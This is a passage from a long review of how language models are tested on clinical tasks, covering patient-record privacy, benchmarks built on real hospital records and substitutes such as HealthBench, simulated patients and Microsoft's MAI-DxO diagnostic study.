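If each summary contained 59 identifiers and the software caught 99% of them, it would miss 590 across 1,000 summaries. If two readers each independently missed 10% of those, about six would remain. The true number would be higher because people tend to overlook the same things, but most of the remaining identifiers would probably be less revealing than a full name.

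Patients whose stories could identify them are harder to protect. Readers can discard notes about events that made the news, but leaving out unusual patients makes a test less useful, and doctors especially need to know how a model performs on rare diseases. Replacing the notes with synthetic records may not remove the risk either. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) found that using GPT to write notes from key phrases in de-identified records did not solve the problem of attackers working out whether a patient's notes were in a model's training data.

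The evidence therefore supports releasing long clinical notes only to approved users, after careful checking, with identifiers replaced by realistic substitutes and dates shifted consistently. It gives much less support to posting the notes openly, because nobody has reliably estimated how many patients a determined stranger could identify from the medical details that remain.

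## Tests on real patient records

Some teams have overcome these obstacles and tested models on real patient records. Such tests can show whether a model finds the right facts in a long file, notices when they change, and carries out the steps it recommends, while exam questions can show little of this.

### Looking up facts about breast cancer patients

The simplest task is looking up a fact in a patient's file. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, using the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment in the Pirkanmaa region of Finland. An oncologist answered up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as which breast contained the tumour and whether the patient had other treatment before surgery. The final test had 1,664 questions.

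The researchers kept the records on an offline system, so they could test only models that ran on their own computers. Of the 16 they tried, 14 fitted into the available memory. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, while a simple program that searched for matching text got 45.4% right. Accuracy varied most on the question about treatment before surgery, which requires comparing dates, ranging from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

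An oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers by Llama-3.1-70B that the marking software had rejected. Fifteen were correct, 15 were wrong in ways that didn't matter clinically, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) contained clinically significant errors. The true rate could be higher, because the oncologist did not routinely review answers that the software had accepted. In another 16 cases, or about 1%, the model answered one wording of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on another wording with the same meaning.

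The 95.3% figure probably overstates how well the model would do on ordinary patient files. The data provider had extracted mainly material relevant to breast cancer, leaving a median of 1,792 words per patient, about 3% of the median for emergency patients in Wisconsin. The instructions to the models also listed the permitted answers.

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also removed some of the hardest questions. The oncologist labelled every case twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 242 of 1,927 cases in which the two answers differed. If the model had answered half of those correctly, its overall accuracy would have been about 90%.

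### A test that a model writes

Cahoon and colleagues used much longer files. Their benchmark, BRIE, has 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. A doctor might ask these questions when admitting the patient to hospital.

To save clinicians' time and limit contamination, Cahoon and colleagues had a model write the questions and asked physicians to check one large batch. They can then run the same procedure on newer records. It works as follows:

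1. The researchers take the note from an adult patient's most recent hospital admission, which describes the patient's history and current problem. They also collect all the patient's earlier notes.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the earlier notes into a list of short, dated facts and removes repeats. This reduces the text to about a third of its length.
3. Gemini reads the list together with the admission note and writes 15 questions with answers. The admission note helps it choose relevant questions, but the answers may use only facts from the earlier notes.
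4. Gemini selects 10 of the 15, favouring questions that are relevant, easy to verify and different from each other.
5. Software finds the latest mention of each supporting fact, which shows how far back in the file a reader has to look.
6. Two physicians check each question, its answer and its supporting facts against the patient's full chart.

Suppose the man with chest pain returns a year later with a bleed. The model might write a question about which anti-clotting drugs he has taken and why they changed. The reference answer would contain three facts: he started on ticagrelor, stopped it because of breathlessness, and then took clopidogrel. A reply that mentions only clopidogrel would contain one of the three facts, for a fact recall of one third.

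The procedure produced 750 questions, of which 675 received complete reviews. Physicians judged 83.7% of these questions clinically relevant and 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart, but found only 73.3% of the questions natural-sounding. Cahoon and colleagues then removed faulty items, leaving 508. This filter was fairly lenient, since an answer could stay if just one of its two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant.

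The researchers tested nine models, with up to five ways of giving each model the notes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest fact recall, at 78%. The models rarely invented anything. In a check of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in their replies. The main problem was omission, especially when the answer was spread over several visits. When asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes from 2020 and May 2022 but left out two admissions later in 2022, which a doctor would have to read the file to notice.

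### Errors in model-written questions

If Gemini leaves a fact off the list, no question can test for it. Physicians can correct a bad question, but they are unlikely to notice a missing one, so the test could omit the one line about a shadow on the man's lung. For four patients, the list was too long for Gemini to read, so the researchers removed facts from hospital stays if the discharge summary didn't mention them. For these patients, the test can't show whether a model would find something that the hospital doctor forgot to include in the summary.

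Errors in the record can also end up in the reference answers. If the medication list includes ticagrelor from a pasted note, the reference answer may name the wrong current drug. A reviewer who knows the chart well might catch the error, even though the answer matches part of the chart.

The test may also have favored Gemini, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the questions and took the test, and a smaller Gemini model marked the replies. A model may more easily reproduce facts that it selected as important. Gemini still did not come first. Its best recall with the most recent notes was 73%, five percentage points below Claude's.

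Many questions also have more than one good answer. Cahoon and colleagues had a model propose other interpretations of 100 questions, and physicians accepted at least one alternative for 87 of them. Average recall rose by 12 percentage points when the researchers scored each reply against whichever answer it matched best. Part of this rise is automatic, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the original. But a reply that covers only the past year may be reasonable if the question doesn't specify a period.

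To test whether BRIE could be renewed without physicians, Cahoon and colleagues generated 1,000 questions about 100 patients admitted in 2026 and used them without any review. Qwen 3.5 27B had an average recall of 70% on the new questions and 73% on the original 508. They see the similar scores as evidence that the test can be updated automatically.

The similar scores are weak evidence that the new questions are good. Qwen also scored 73% on the full set of 675, including the 167 items the filter later removed, so average recall barely changes when a quarter of the items are faulty. If the error rates from the first batch still apply, about 160 of the 1,000 new questions are clinically irrelevant and about 80 have answers that conflict with the chart. Physicians could check a random 100 questions from each new batch at little cost to see whether quality had fallen.

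### Carrying out a doctor's work

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could act on facts as well as look them up. They adapted 100 tasks in 21 specialties from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The records came from Stanford's de-identified archive, and the researchers changed dates, demographic details and some clinical values to protect patients further.

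Each agent works in a copy of a record system. It has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 operations on average. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. Software checks whether the agent's orders are correct, for example in drug and dose, and a model grades the agent's reasoning and notes.

The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the best open-weight model, at 19%. These scores look low partly because an agent has to complete the whole task to get credit. The 100 tasks contain 670 separate checkpoints, or about 6.7 each. If an agent passed each checkpoint independently with probability p, its success rate would be:

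success rate = p^6.7

For a success rate of 46%, p is about 0.89, so an agent could get nearly nine steps in ten right and still fail most tasks. This is a serious weakness if the agent works alone, but less serious if a doctor checks each step.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 28% of the tasks. If it had the same 46% chance of success on every task, this figure would be about 10% (0.46³), so it must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A hospital would need to know which tasks it does reliably before relying on it.

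Exam questions can't detect some of these errors. Agents often wrote in the note that a patient needed a test or drug but never placed the order. On an exam, choosing "order a CT scan" would have earned full marks. Claude Opus 4.6 also said a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the record listed one.

### Harmful advice

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also used Stanford's electronic consultations, but to study how much harm a model's advice could do. They posted the paper in December 2025, and the expanded 2026 version has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, plus ten altered versions of each.

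For every case, the researchers compiled a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). A model then compares the advice being tested with the list.

The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the 24 systems in the main comparison. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. The four systems with the lowest rates were clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system's advice was safer than inaction.

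These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, not actual rates of injury. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the marking is strict and often counts an action as missing when the advice only implies it.

As with several questions about one patient, scores on different versions of a case are not independent. The standard correction gives the equivalent number of independent cases:

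equivalent cases = 1,100 / (1 + 10 × r)

Here r is the correlation between scores on different versions of the same case. Wu and colleagues report values from 0.5 to 0.85, so the test is equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent cases. They allow for this in their margins of error.

In a separate experiment, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each. They scored higher when they could use AI than when they couldn't, but they often left out good suggestions from the model.

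### One specialty in depth

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of work within a single specialty, cardiology. Its 2,263 items come from the records and examination data of Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Its 13 datasets cover tasks that include writing admission records, calculating risk scores, reading heart tracings, treating emergencies and talking to patients. Sixteen cardiologists prepared the items and reference answers, and two senior colleagues checked them.

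GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the seven models, at 62.6 out of 100. The models did best at combining test reports into one section of a record (an average of 86.4) and very badly at reading heart tracings (17.3).

For written answers, Li and colleagues scored overall quality and the share of required points included. In emergency treatment, answers averaged 86.8 for quality but included only 34.8% of the required points. A plan can sound sensible and still omit a warning about a dangerous drug combination or when to call for help. Li and colleagues say the combined score gives more weight to the required points, but the score for this task, 60.8, is the simple average of the two.

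The ethics result is suspicious because models averaged 17.3% on 215 five-option questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing. A scrambled answer key would produce about the same score, however good the models were. Li and colleagues mention errors in the key or in the order of options as possible causes and call for an expert audit. Until someone does this audit, the score is not evidence that models are bad at medical ethics.

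### How real the records are

Researchers use "real-world" loosely. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of "real-world clinical practice text", with 87 tasks from 59 datasets in nine languages. Some tasks use patient records from MIMIC, for example to predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. But 19 tasks use online conversations between patients and doctors, and the paper groups the other 68 together as coming from notes in patient records or case reports.

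A case report is an article that a doctor writes about a notable patient. The patient is real, but the doctor selects and arranges the facts for readers, much as the writer of an exam question does. The three Norwegian tasks are even further from practice because they come from NorSynthClinical, a collection of invented notes. The title is therefore misleading for part of BRIDGE.

BRIDGE also criticizes MedHELM for using limited patient data, although Bedi and colleagues based 12 of MedHELM's benchmarks on patient records. Both combine record-based tasks with others, so scores for individual tasks are a better guide to how models handle records than overall scores.

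The overall BRIDGE score is hard to interpret because it averages accuracy with measures such as word overlap, on which even a good summary can score far below 100. The best of 95 models reached 55.5 out of 100 when given five examples per task. Wu and colleagues call the 48-point difference between DeepSeek-R1's 44.2 on BRIDGE and its 92 on licensing-exam questions "sobering", but because of how BRIDGE is scored, that difference doesn't measure how much harder clinical work is.

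Tests based on patient records often remove some of the gaps and contradictions in those records. For NOHARM, physicians changed details such as ages, laboratory values and drug lists so that nobody could recognise the patients. Reviewers then made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of cases. The added details must have filled some of the gaps in context that Wu and colleagues say their cases preserve. Li and colleagues excluded records with contradictions that they couldn't resolve or events that they couldn't put in order.

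These changes are reasonable because experts must be able to defend a test's answers and patients need protection. But the changes can also remove contradictions and gaps, which are among the main reasons to use patient records, so a model that does well on a tidied record may still fail on the original.

### Past care as the right answer

Patient records are a good source of answers for test questions about what happened. A record usually shows whether a patient had chemotherapy, for example, but it is much less reliable on whether the patient should have had it.

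When the man with chest pain became breathless on ticagrelor, another cardiologist might have waited a few more days before switching him, since this side effect often passes. If the answer key is based only on what his doctor did, a model that recommends waiting will lose marks. His recovery wouldn't prove his doctor right, because nobody knows how he would have done if he had stayed on ticagrelor.

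An answer key based on past care can reward a model for repeating a hospital's habits, including bad ones. It can also penalize a model for doing better than the doctor. For example, if a specialist forgot to recommend a useful blood test, a model that suggests the test appears to have made an error.

The NOHARM reviews suggest this is a common problem. The original cases came with specialists' replies, but the specialists who reviewed them often wanted to add a test or an acceptable alternative. The 61% figure includes cases in which the reviewers only added missing details, so the share of replies they changed is unknown. Still, a test that used the original replies as its answer key would have marked some good advice as wrong.

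Rating many possible actions is a better method, because it lets several treatments count as correct. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study mostly agreed with each other. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, their three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. But the method takes a lot of work, with 12,747 ratings for 100 cases. Doctors with similar training may also share mistaken habits, and most of the specialists in this study worked in academic medical centres.

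BRIDGE uses the answers supplied with its source datasets. Some came from expert reviewers and others from data in hospitals' own systems. Wu and colleagues did not have clinicians recheck these answers, so mistakes in the original data remain in the answer key.

### Few hospitals and few patients

The studies differ greatly in size and in who can repeat them:

| Study | Source | Size | Models or systems | Who can obtain the data |
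|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | Pirkanmaa, Finland | 183 patients, 1,664 questions | 14 | No outside access to the records; synthetic examples only |
| Cahoon and colleagues (BRIE) | Stanford | 68 patients, 508 questions | 9 | People who complete ethics training and sign a data use agreement |
| Liu and colleagues (PhysicianBench) | Stanford | 100 tasks | 12 | Open release |
| Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) | Stanford | 100 cases, 1,100 items | 24 in the main comparison | 30% public, 70% private |
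| Li and colleagues (CardioBench) | Zhongshan Hospital, Shanghai | 2,263 items | 7 | Available through the MedBench testing platform |
| Wu and colleagues (BRIDGE) | 59 existing datasets | 87 tasks | 95 | Some datasets open, others on request from their owners |

Three of the six tests rely on Stanford, as do many of MedHELM's private tests. BRIE and NOHARM both found that models err mainly by leaving things out, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding from two unrelated hospitals. CardioBench's emergency answers also had missing points, which provides some independent support.

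The number of patients also limits what the scores can show. Liu and colleagues report a success rate for GPT-5.5 of 46.3%, plus or minus 1.2 points, which is the variation between three runs on the same 100 tasks. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 10 points for other tasks of the same kind. The tasks cover 21 specialties, so each specialty has fewer than five on average, far too few to judge whether a model is safe to use in any one of them.

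BRIE has about seven questions per patient, so its results are clustered by patient too. Each patient also had at least 100 earlier notes, so BRIE is a good test of searching long files, but its patients are a poor sample of everyone who comes to hospital.

PhysicianBench is public, so other researchers can easily repeat it, but its tasks may end up in training data, and patients' privacy depends on how well the researchers altered the records. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues published 30% of the items in NOHARM and kept the rest private. They then deliberately gave two models the public answers. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public items but not on the private ones, and no other model showed this pattern. A hospital could split its own test the same way, letting outsiders inspect a sample without releasing every patient's case.

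## Tests on substitutes for patient records

Researchers who can't get patient records, or who want to publish a test in full, can use simulated patients, synthetic records or conversations written for the test. They can post this material online and use it to test any company's model, but the results may not be the same on real patients.

### Conversations marked with a rubric

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health that OpenAI released in May 2025. Models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The scoring rubrics, developed by 262 physicians, contain 48,562 criteria.

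Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. A model judge then decides which criteria in that conversation's rubric the reply meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

Suppose the man with chest pain had asked a chatbot whether to take an antacid and lie down. The rubric and the marks for one reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
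|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +6 | Yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +4 | No |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −8 | Yes |

The score is:

score = points earned / total positive points = (10 + 6 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 0.4

Without the suggestion about the antacid, the reply would have scored 0.8. Halving the score may be too lenient, since a man who tries the antacid first could die waiting for it to work. The physicians who write a rubric choose its weights, and other physicians might have chosen different ones. A very bad reply can score below zero, but the benchmark's overall average can't.

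### One reply per conversation

At most 56% of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations have several turns, meaning more than one message from the user, though Gong and colleagues wrongly describe all of them that way. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified 3,692 of the conversations as coming from consumers, and found that 2,193 of these had one turn and 1,499 had several. Even if all 1,308 remaining conversations had several turns, the total would be 2,807. If they divide in the same way as the consumer ones, the total is about 2,000, or 41%.

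Even in HealthBench's longer conversations, the model writes only the last reply. It may earn points for asking a patient whether his pain spreads to his arm, but the patient never answers. HealthBench therefore can't show whether a model makes good use of the answers to its questions.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, has the model write every reply in a conversation but scores only the last one. Models averaged 0.742 on 299 single-turn tasks and 0.685 on 419 multi-turn tasks, though the multi-turn tasks may have been harder or had stricter rubrics. The researchers also tried to measure whether replies got worse from turn to turn, but dropped the analysis because clinicians couldn't agree on how to label individual turns. Agreement was about 0.03 for individual turns and 0.64 for final replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

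### Questions from clinicians

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote the conversations, and the tasks cover questions about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. These tasks are closer to clinical work than most of HealthBench, but the model is still given only the conversation, so it doesn't have to search a patient's file for relevant details, such as a mention of a shadow on a scan.

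The table combines OpenAI's results on HealthBench with the HealthBench Professional scores that Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, list beside their own system's:

| System | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | – |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | – |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 48.1% |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | – | – | 59.0% |
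| MDIA | – | – | 62.7% |
| Physicians | – | – | 43.7% |

HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because the models of the time did badly on them, so GPT-4o's zero is partly a result of the selection. The HealthBench scores in the table date from 2025, and newer models have probably passed them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that the company's free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performs about as well as its most advanced models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional.

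The company TietAI built the MDIA system from Google's Gemini models and employs both of the paper's authors, Cruz and Rey-Blanco. They acknowledge that MDIA's lead of 3.7 points over ChatGPT for Clinicians is within the margin of error.

Technical choices changed MDIA's score by more than that. In one task, the user asks about a diet for bowel problems and then asks for a table of permitted foods. A model that receives only the second message can't know which diet the user means. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sent an earlier version of MDIA the whole conversation instead of only the last message, its score rose by 5.0 points with one judge and 6.3 with another. Only 115 of the 525 tasks have a follow-up message, so the average gain on those tasks must have been roughly 23 to 29 points.

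Changing the judge affected the score about as much. Another version scored 61.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 67.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may give higher scores to answers from its own family of models, or it may give higher scores in general. Either way, a lead of a few points means little unless both systems had the same judge and received the conversations in the same form.

### Whether the marking is fair

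The physicians' score of 43.7% could mean that models answer such questions better than doctors do, or that the rubrics reward long, exhaustive replies that doctors rarely write. OpenAI has some evidence for the first explanation. It asked physicians to write responses to a set of health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians, rather than a model, then reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those written by physicians. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and answering strangers' messages in a chat is a small part of a doctor's job.

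OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplied GPT-4.1 as its original judge, and sells some of the models that score highest on it. In the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature Medicine* study that compared Gemini with OpenEvidence, a reviewer objected to this "epistemic circularity". In response, the researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of models from three companies. OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care* quotes a related concern from Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai in New York, that grading by a model "may hide errors shared by both model and grader".

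The rubrics reduce that risk because the judge only checks whether a reply contains a point physicians have already chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. But if a reply includes a wrong dose that no criterion mentions, the judge may not deduct anything.

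The physicians' criteria may also suit some countries better than others. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) examined 244 replies by Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, to HealthBench questions. The replies generally got low scores, including several that local health care providers had rated highly. "Several" is too vague to show how common the problem is, but a rubric could plausibly reward, for example, recommending a test that the nearest clinic doesn't offer.

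### What test writers leave out

Test writers can invent any patient, including ones whose records a hospital would never release, but the public test sets are rather uniform. Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple had GPT-5.2 classify 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks, including HealthBench. Only 110 questions (0.6%) contained text copied from a patient record, although patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain such documents. Questions about children and people over 65 together made up less than 11%.

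Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because people may ask a chatbot about things they would never take to a doctor. The shortage of questions about dangerous situations is harder to justify. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, but 62 of these were posts from a medical forum, and only nine came from HealthBench or the two sets of questions based on fitness trackers. *DistressBench*, which has 718 tasks, shows that researchers can fill this kind of gap without patient records.

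### Patients who answer only when asked

A simulated patient reveals facts only in reply to questions. In CRAFT-MD, the test by Johri and colleagues, a second model receives the vignette and plays the patient. The man with chest pain, for example, would begin by complaining of the pain. He would mention his left arm if asked where the pain spread, and his smoking if asked about that. The model under test determines when it has enough information to make a diagnosis.

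The drop in accuracy from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% in conversation could have several causes. The model may have asked too few questions, or asked the right ones and lost track of the answers. The simulated patient may also have answered badly, which would be a fault in the test. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require reading the transcripts. The models tested are now old, so the gap could be much smaller for current ones.

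AgentClinic, another simulation, lets the model order tests as well as ask questions. Warner and colleagues include it in their open collection of benchmarks and consider it closer to real use than most of the others, because the model has to work with incomplete information.

Simulated patients are usually easier to deal with than real ones. A real patient might call his pain indigestion, deny smoking because his wife is in the room, and tell each person who asks a different time that the pain started. A designer can instruct the simulator to behave like this, but has to guess how often real patients do.

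### Microsoft's simulated diagnoses

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case works like this:

1. The doctor or AI system reads a short summary of the patient's problem.
2. It asks a question or orders a test.
3. Another model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the finding that the doctor or system asked for. The estimated cost of any test goes on the bill.
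4. These steps repeat until the doctor or system settles on a diagnosis, which should match the published one.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, describes their roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for contradictions.

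In one case, a patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Physicians without reference materials got 22% of the journal cases right, according to 박's Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026).

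With 304 cases, the margin of error for MAI-DxO's 83% is about 4 points, so chance can't explain a lead of 47 points. Part of the lead might come from comparing the system with generalists working alone. According to the Korean report, TechCrunch criticized this comparison because hospitals would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. The lead was smaller, at 33 points, on the emergency cases, as one would expect if generalists are at their greatest disadvantage with rare diseases. Comparing the system with teams of specialists would be a fairer test of whether it beats hospital care.

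### What published cases leave out

Journals choose cases because they are instructive, and nearly all of the published cases end with a firm diagnosis. Patients who turn out to be healthy, or who recover before getting a diagnosis, rarely appear. A test built from published cases therefore rewards a model for suspecting rare diseases and hardly ever penalizes a false alarm.

Suppose 10,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and bruises, and ten of them have scurvy. A system that recognises 83% of scurvy cases would find about eight. If it also wrongly suggested scurvy for 2% of the others, it would raise about 200 false alarms, and only 4% of its suggestions would be right. These numbers are invented, but they show how a system that scores very well on journal cases could waste a clinic's time. Microsoft's emergency cases are a better guide, but the Korean report suggests they come from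 patients whom the hospital admitted, which would leave out everyone who went home the same day.

A published case also contains results only for the tests that the patient's doctors ordered. If a model orders a different test, the gatekeeper has to make up a result or reply that there is none. Replying that there is none would hint that the test is unimportant. A made-up result is likely to fit the known diagnosis, whereas real tests sometimes give false or confusing results.

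A simulation also cannot show what happens to patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point and notes that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic records resemble long patient files more closely than conversations or journal cases do. Some programs use statistics and rules about how diseases develop to generate a fictional patient's medical history, as tables of diagnoses, drugs and test results. Synthea, a free program from the American research organization MITRE, works this way. For free-text notes, researchers usually have a language model write from an outline or rewrite a real record.

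Suppose a designer wants to test whether a model notices the man's change of drug. She asks a language model to write four daily notes and to leave the old drug in the last two. Because she planted the error herself, she knows the right answer, which she couldn't be certain of with real records.

A tester who plants errors in artificial patient notes can plant only the errors she has thought of. A language model asked for a hospital note tends to write a clear and consistent one, without the repetition found in real notes. The tester can add copied passages and ambiguous abbreviations, but she needs to have seen real records to know how many to add and where.

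A model may also score better on synthetic records that it wrote, because it is likely to interpret its own phrasing easily. Using a model to rewrite real records still leaves some risk to patients' privacy.

### The case for substitutes

Substitutes have advantages over real records, even for a hospital with plenty of records. A simulated patient can answer questions that a real patient's record doesn't cover, and a hundred models can interview the same patient under the same conditions. Researchers can also change one detail, such as the patient's sex, and see whether a model's advice changes.

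Invented cases are also useful for testing dangerous situations. A hospital may have only a few records of patients who took a particular fatal combination of drugs, and it would be wrong to wait for more. A test writer can produce fifty such cases in a day and publish them all, so that other people can find her mistakes. The errors that *Beyond the Rubric* reports were found because HealthBench's rubrics are public.

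### Whether rankings carry over

A hospital that picks a model from a substitute test wants to know whether its own records would have led to the same choice. There is little direct evidence on this for synthetic records. Hellemans and colleagues trained de-identification software on synthetic notes, but that concerns whether such notes are useful for training a model, not whether they can be used to rank several. A hospital could easily check this by testing ten models on real notes and on synthetic versions of them, then comparing the two rankings.

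A common measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Warner and colleagues' results show how much rankings can differ between two kinds of substitute. Eight models appear both among their top twelve on tests with a checkable answer, such as exam questions, and in their results on open-ended tests, which include HealthBench:

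| Model | Rank on checkable tests | Rank on open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 8 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 96, so the correlation is 1 − 576/504, or about −0.14. For these eight models, the first ranking does not help predict the second. The correlation would be higher with weak models included, since they tend to do badly on everything. The judges may also have affected the result. An OpenAI model did some or all of the marking on most of the open-ended tests, and OpenAI's models took three of the top four places.

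The best evidence on real questions comes from the *Nature Medicine* study. To answer their reviewer, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians rated six systems' answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Gemini (3.62), GPT (3.54) and Claude (3.52) scored higher than Google's AI Overview (3.27), OpenEvidence (3.24) and UpToDate (3.17), a clinical reference tool. Differences within each group of three were not significant. General-purpose models had also scored higher than the two clinical tools on HealthBench.

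HealthBench scores therefore predicted which group would do better, but nobody knows whether its scores can identify the best of three strong models. Even the order of the groups may depend on the test, since clinical tools made the fewest severe errors on NOHARM's real consultations.

Results from an older model, OpenAI's o1, give some indirect support to Microsoft's comparison with physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which o1 did better than physicians on both difficult reasoning tasks and real emergency cases. On the emergency cases, o1 was right or close to right 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This lead on real cases was much smaller than the leads Microsoft reports for MAI-DxO in simulation.

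### Whether errors carry over

Two tests can rank models in the same order and still reveal different errors. One model might miss old facts in a long file, while another might use a pasted drug list without checking it. Both could score 95% on short, tidy synthetic notes, and those scores would not warn a hospital of either problem.

In the *Nature Medicine* study, one weakness found on HealthBench also appeared in answers to real questions. The clinical tools lost marks on HealthBench for incomplete answers and poor communication, and when the physicians rated answers to real questions, they gave OpenEvidence an average of only 2.84 out of 4 for clarity. But those questions were short messages, so the ratings provide little evidence about errors that arise in long files. A hospital could test whether synthetic notes expose such errors by listing the mistakes a model makes on the hospital's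 real notes and checking how many of the same kinds appear when the model reads the synthetic ones.

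## Test suites that aim to cover many clinical tasks

A hospital that wants one model for several jobs needs a score for each job, and the scores should come from the same procedure. Some researchers therefore combine dozens of benchmarks into a test suite and test every model with the same instructions and marking rules. MedHELM, from Stanford, aims to cover the whole range of medical work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes its final version, which has 37 benchmarks.

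### How clinicians checked the list of tasks

MedHELM's 121 tasks started as a list of 98. Bedi and colleagues compiled that list, with a clinician's help, from the tasks in the 2025 review of 519 studies and grouped it into 21 subcategories and five categories. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions.

The clinicians first matched each subcategory to a category, and 96.7% of the subcategories went where the researchers had intended. They then rated how fully the list covered routine medical work, giving it an average of 4.21 out of 5. They also made 107 comments, which the researchers used to expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

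The 96.7% result shows that the headings are clear, but the test was easy. Almost anyone would put "documenting patient visits" under clinical documentation. The 4.21 rating is better evidence of completeness, though it applies to the draft and comes only from practising clinicians, who do just part of the work. MedHELM names administrators, office staff and billing specialists as the people who carry out administrative tasks, but the survey did not include them. A hospital scheduler, for example, might have listed tasks that a cardiologist never sees.

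### Matching benchmarks to the list

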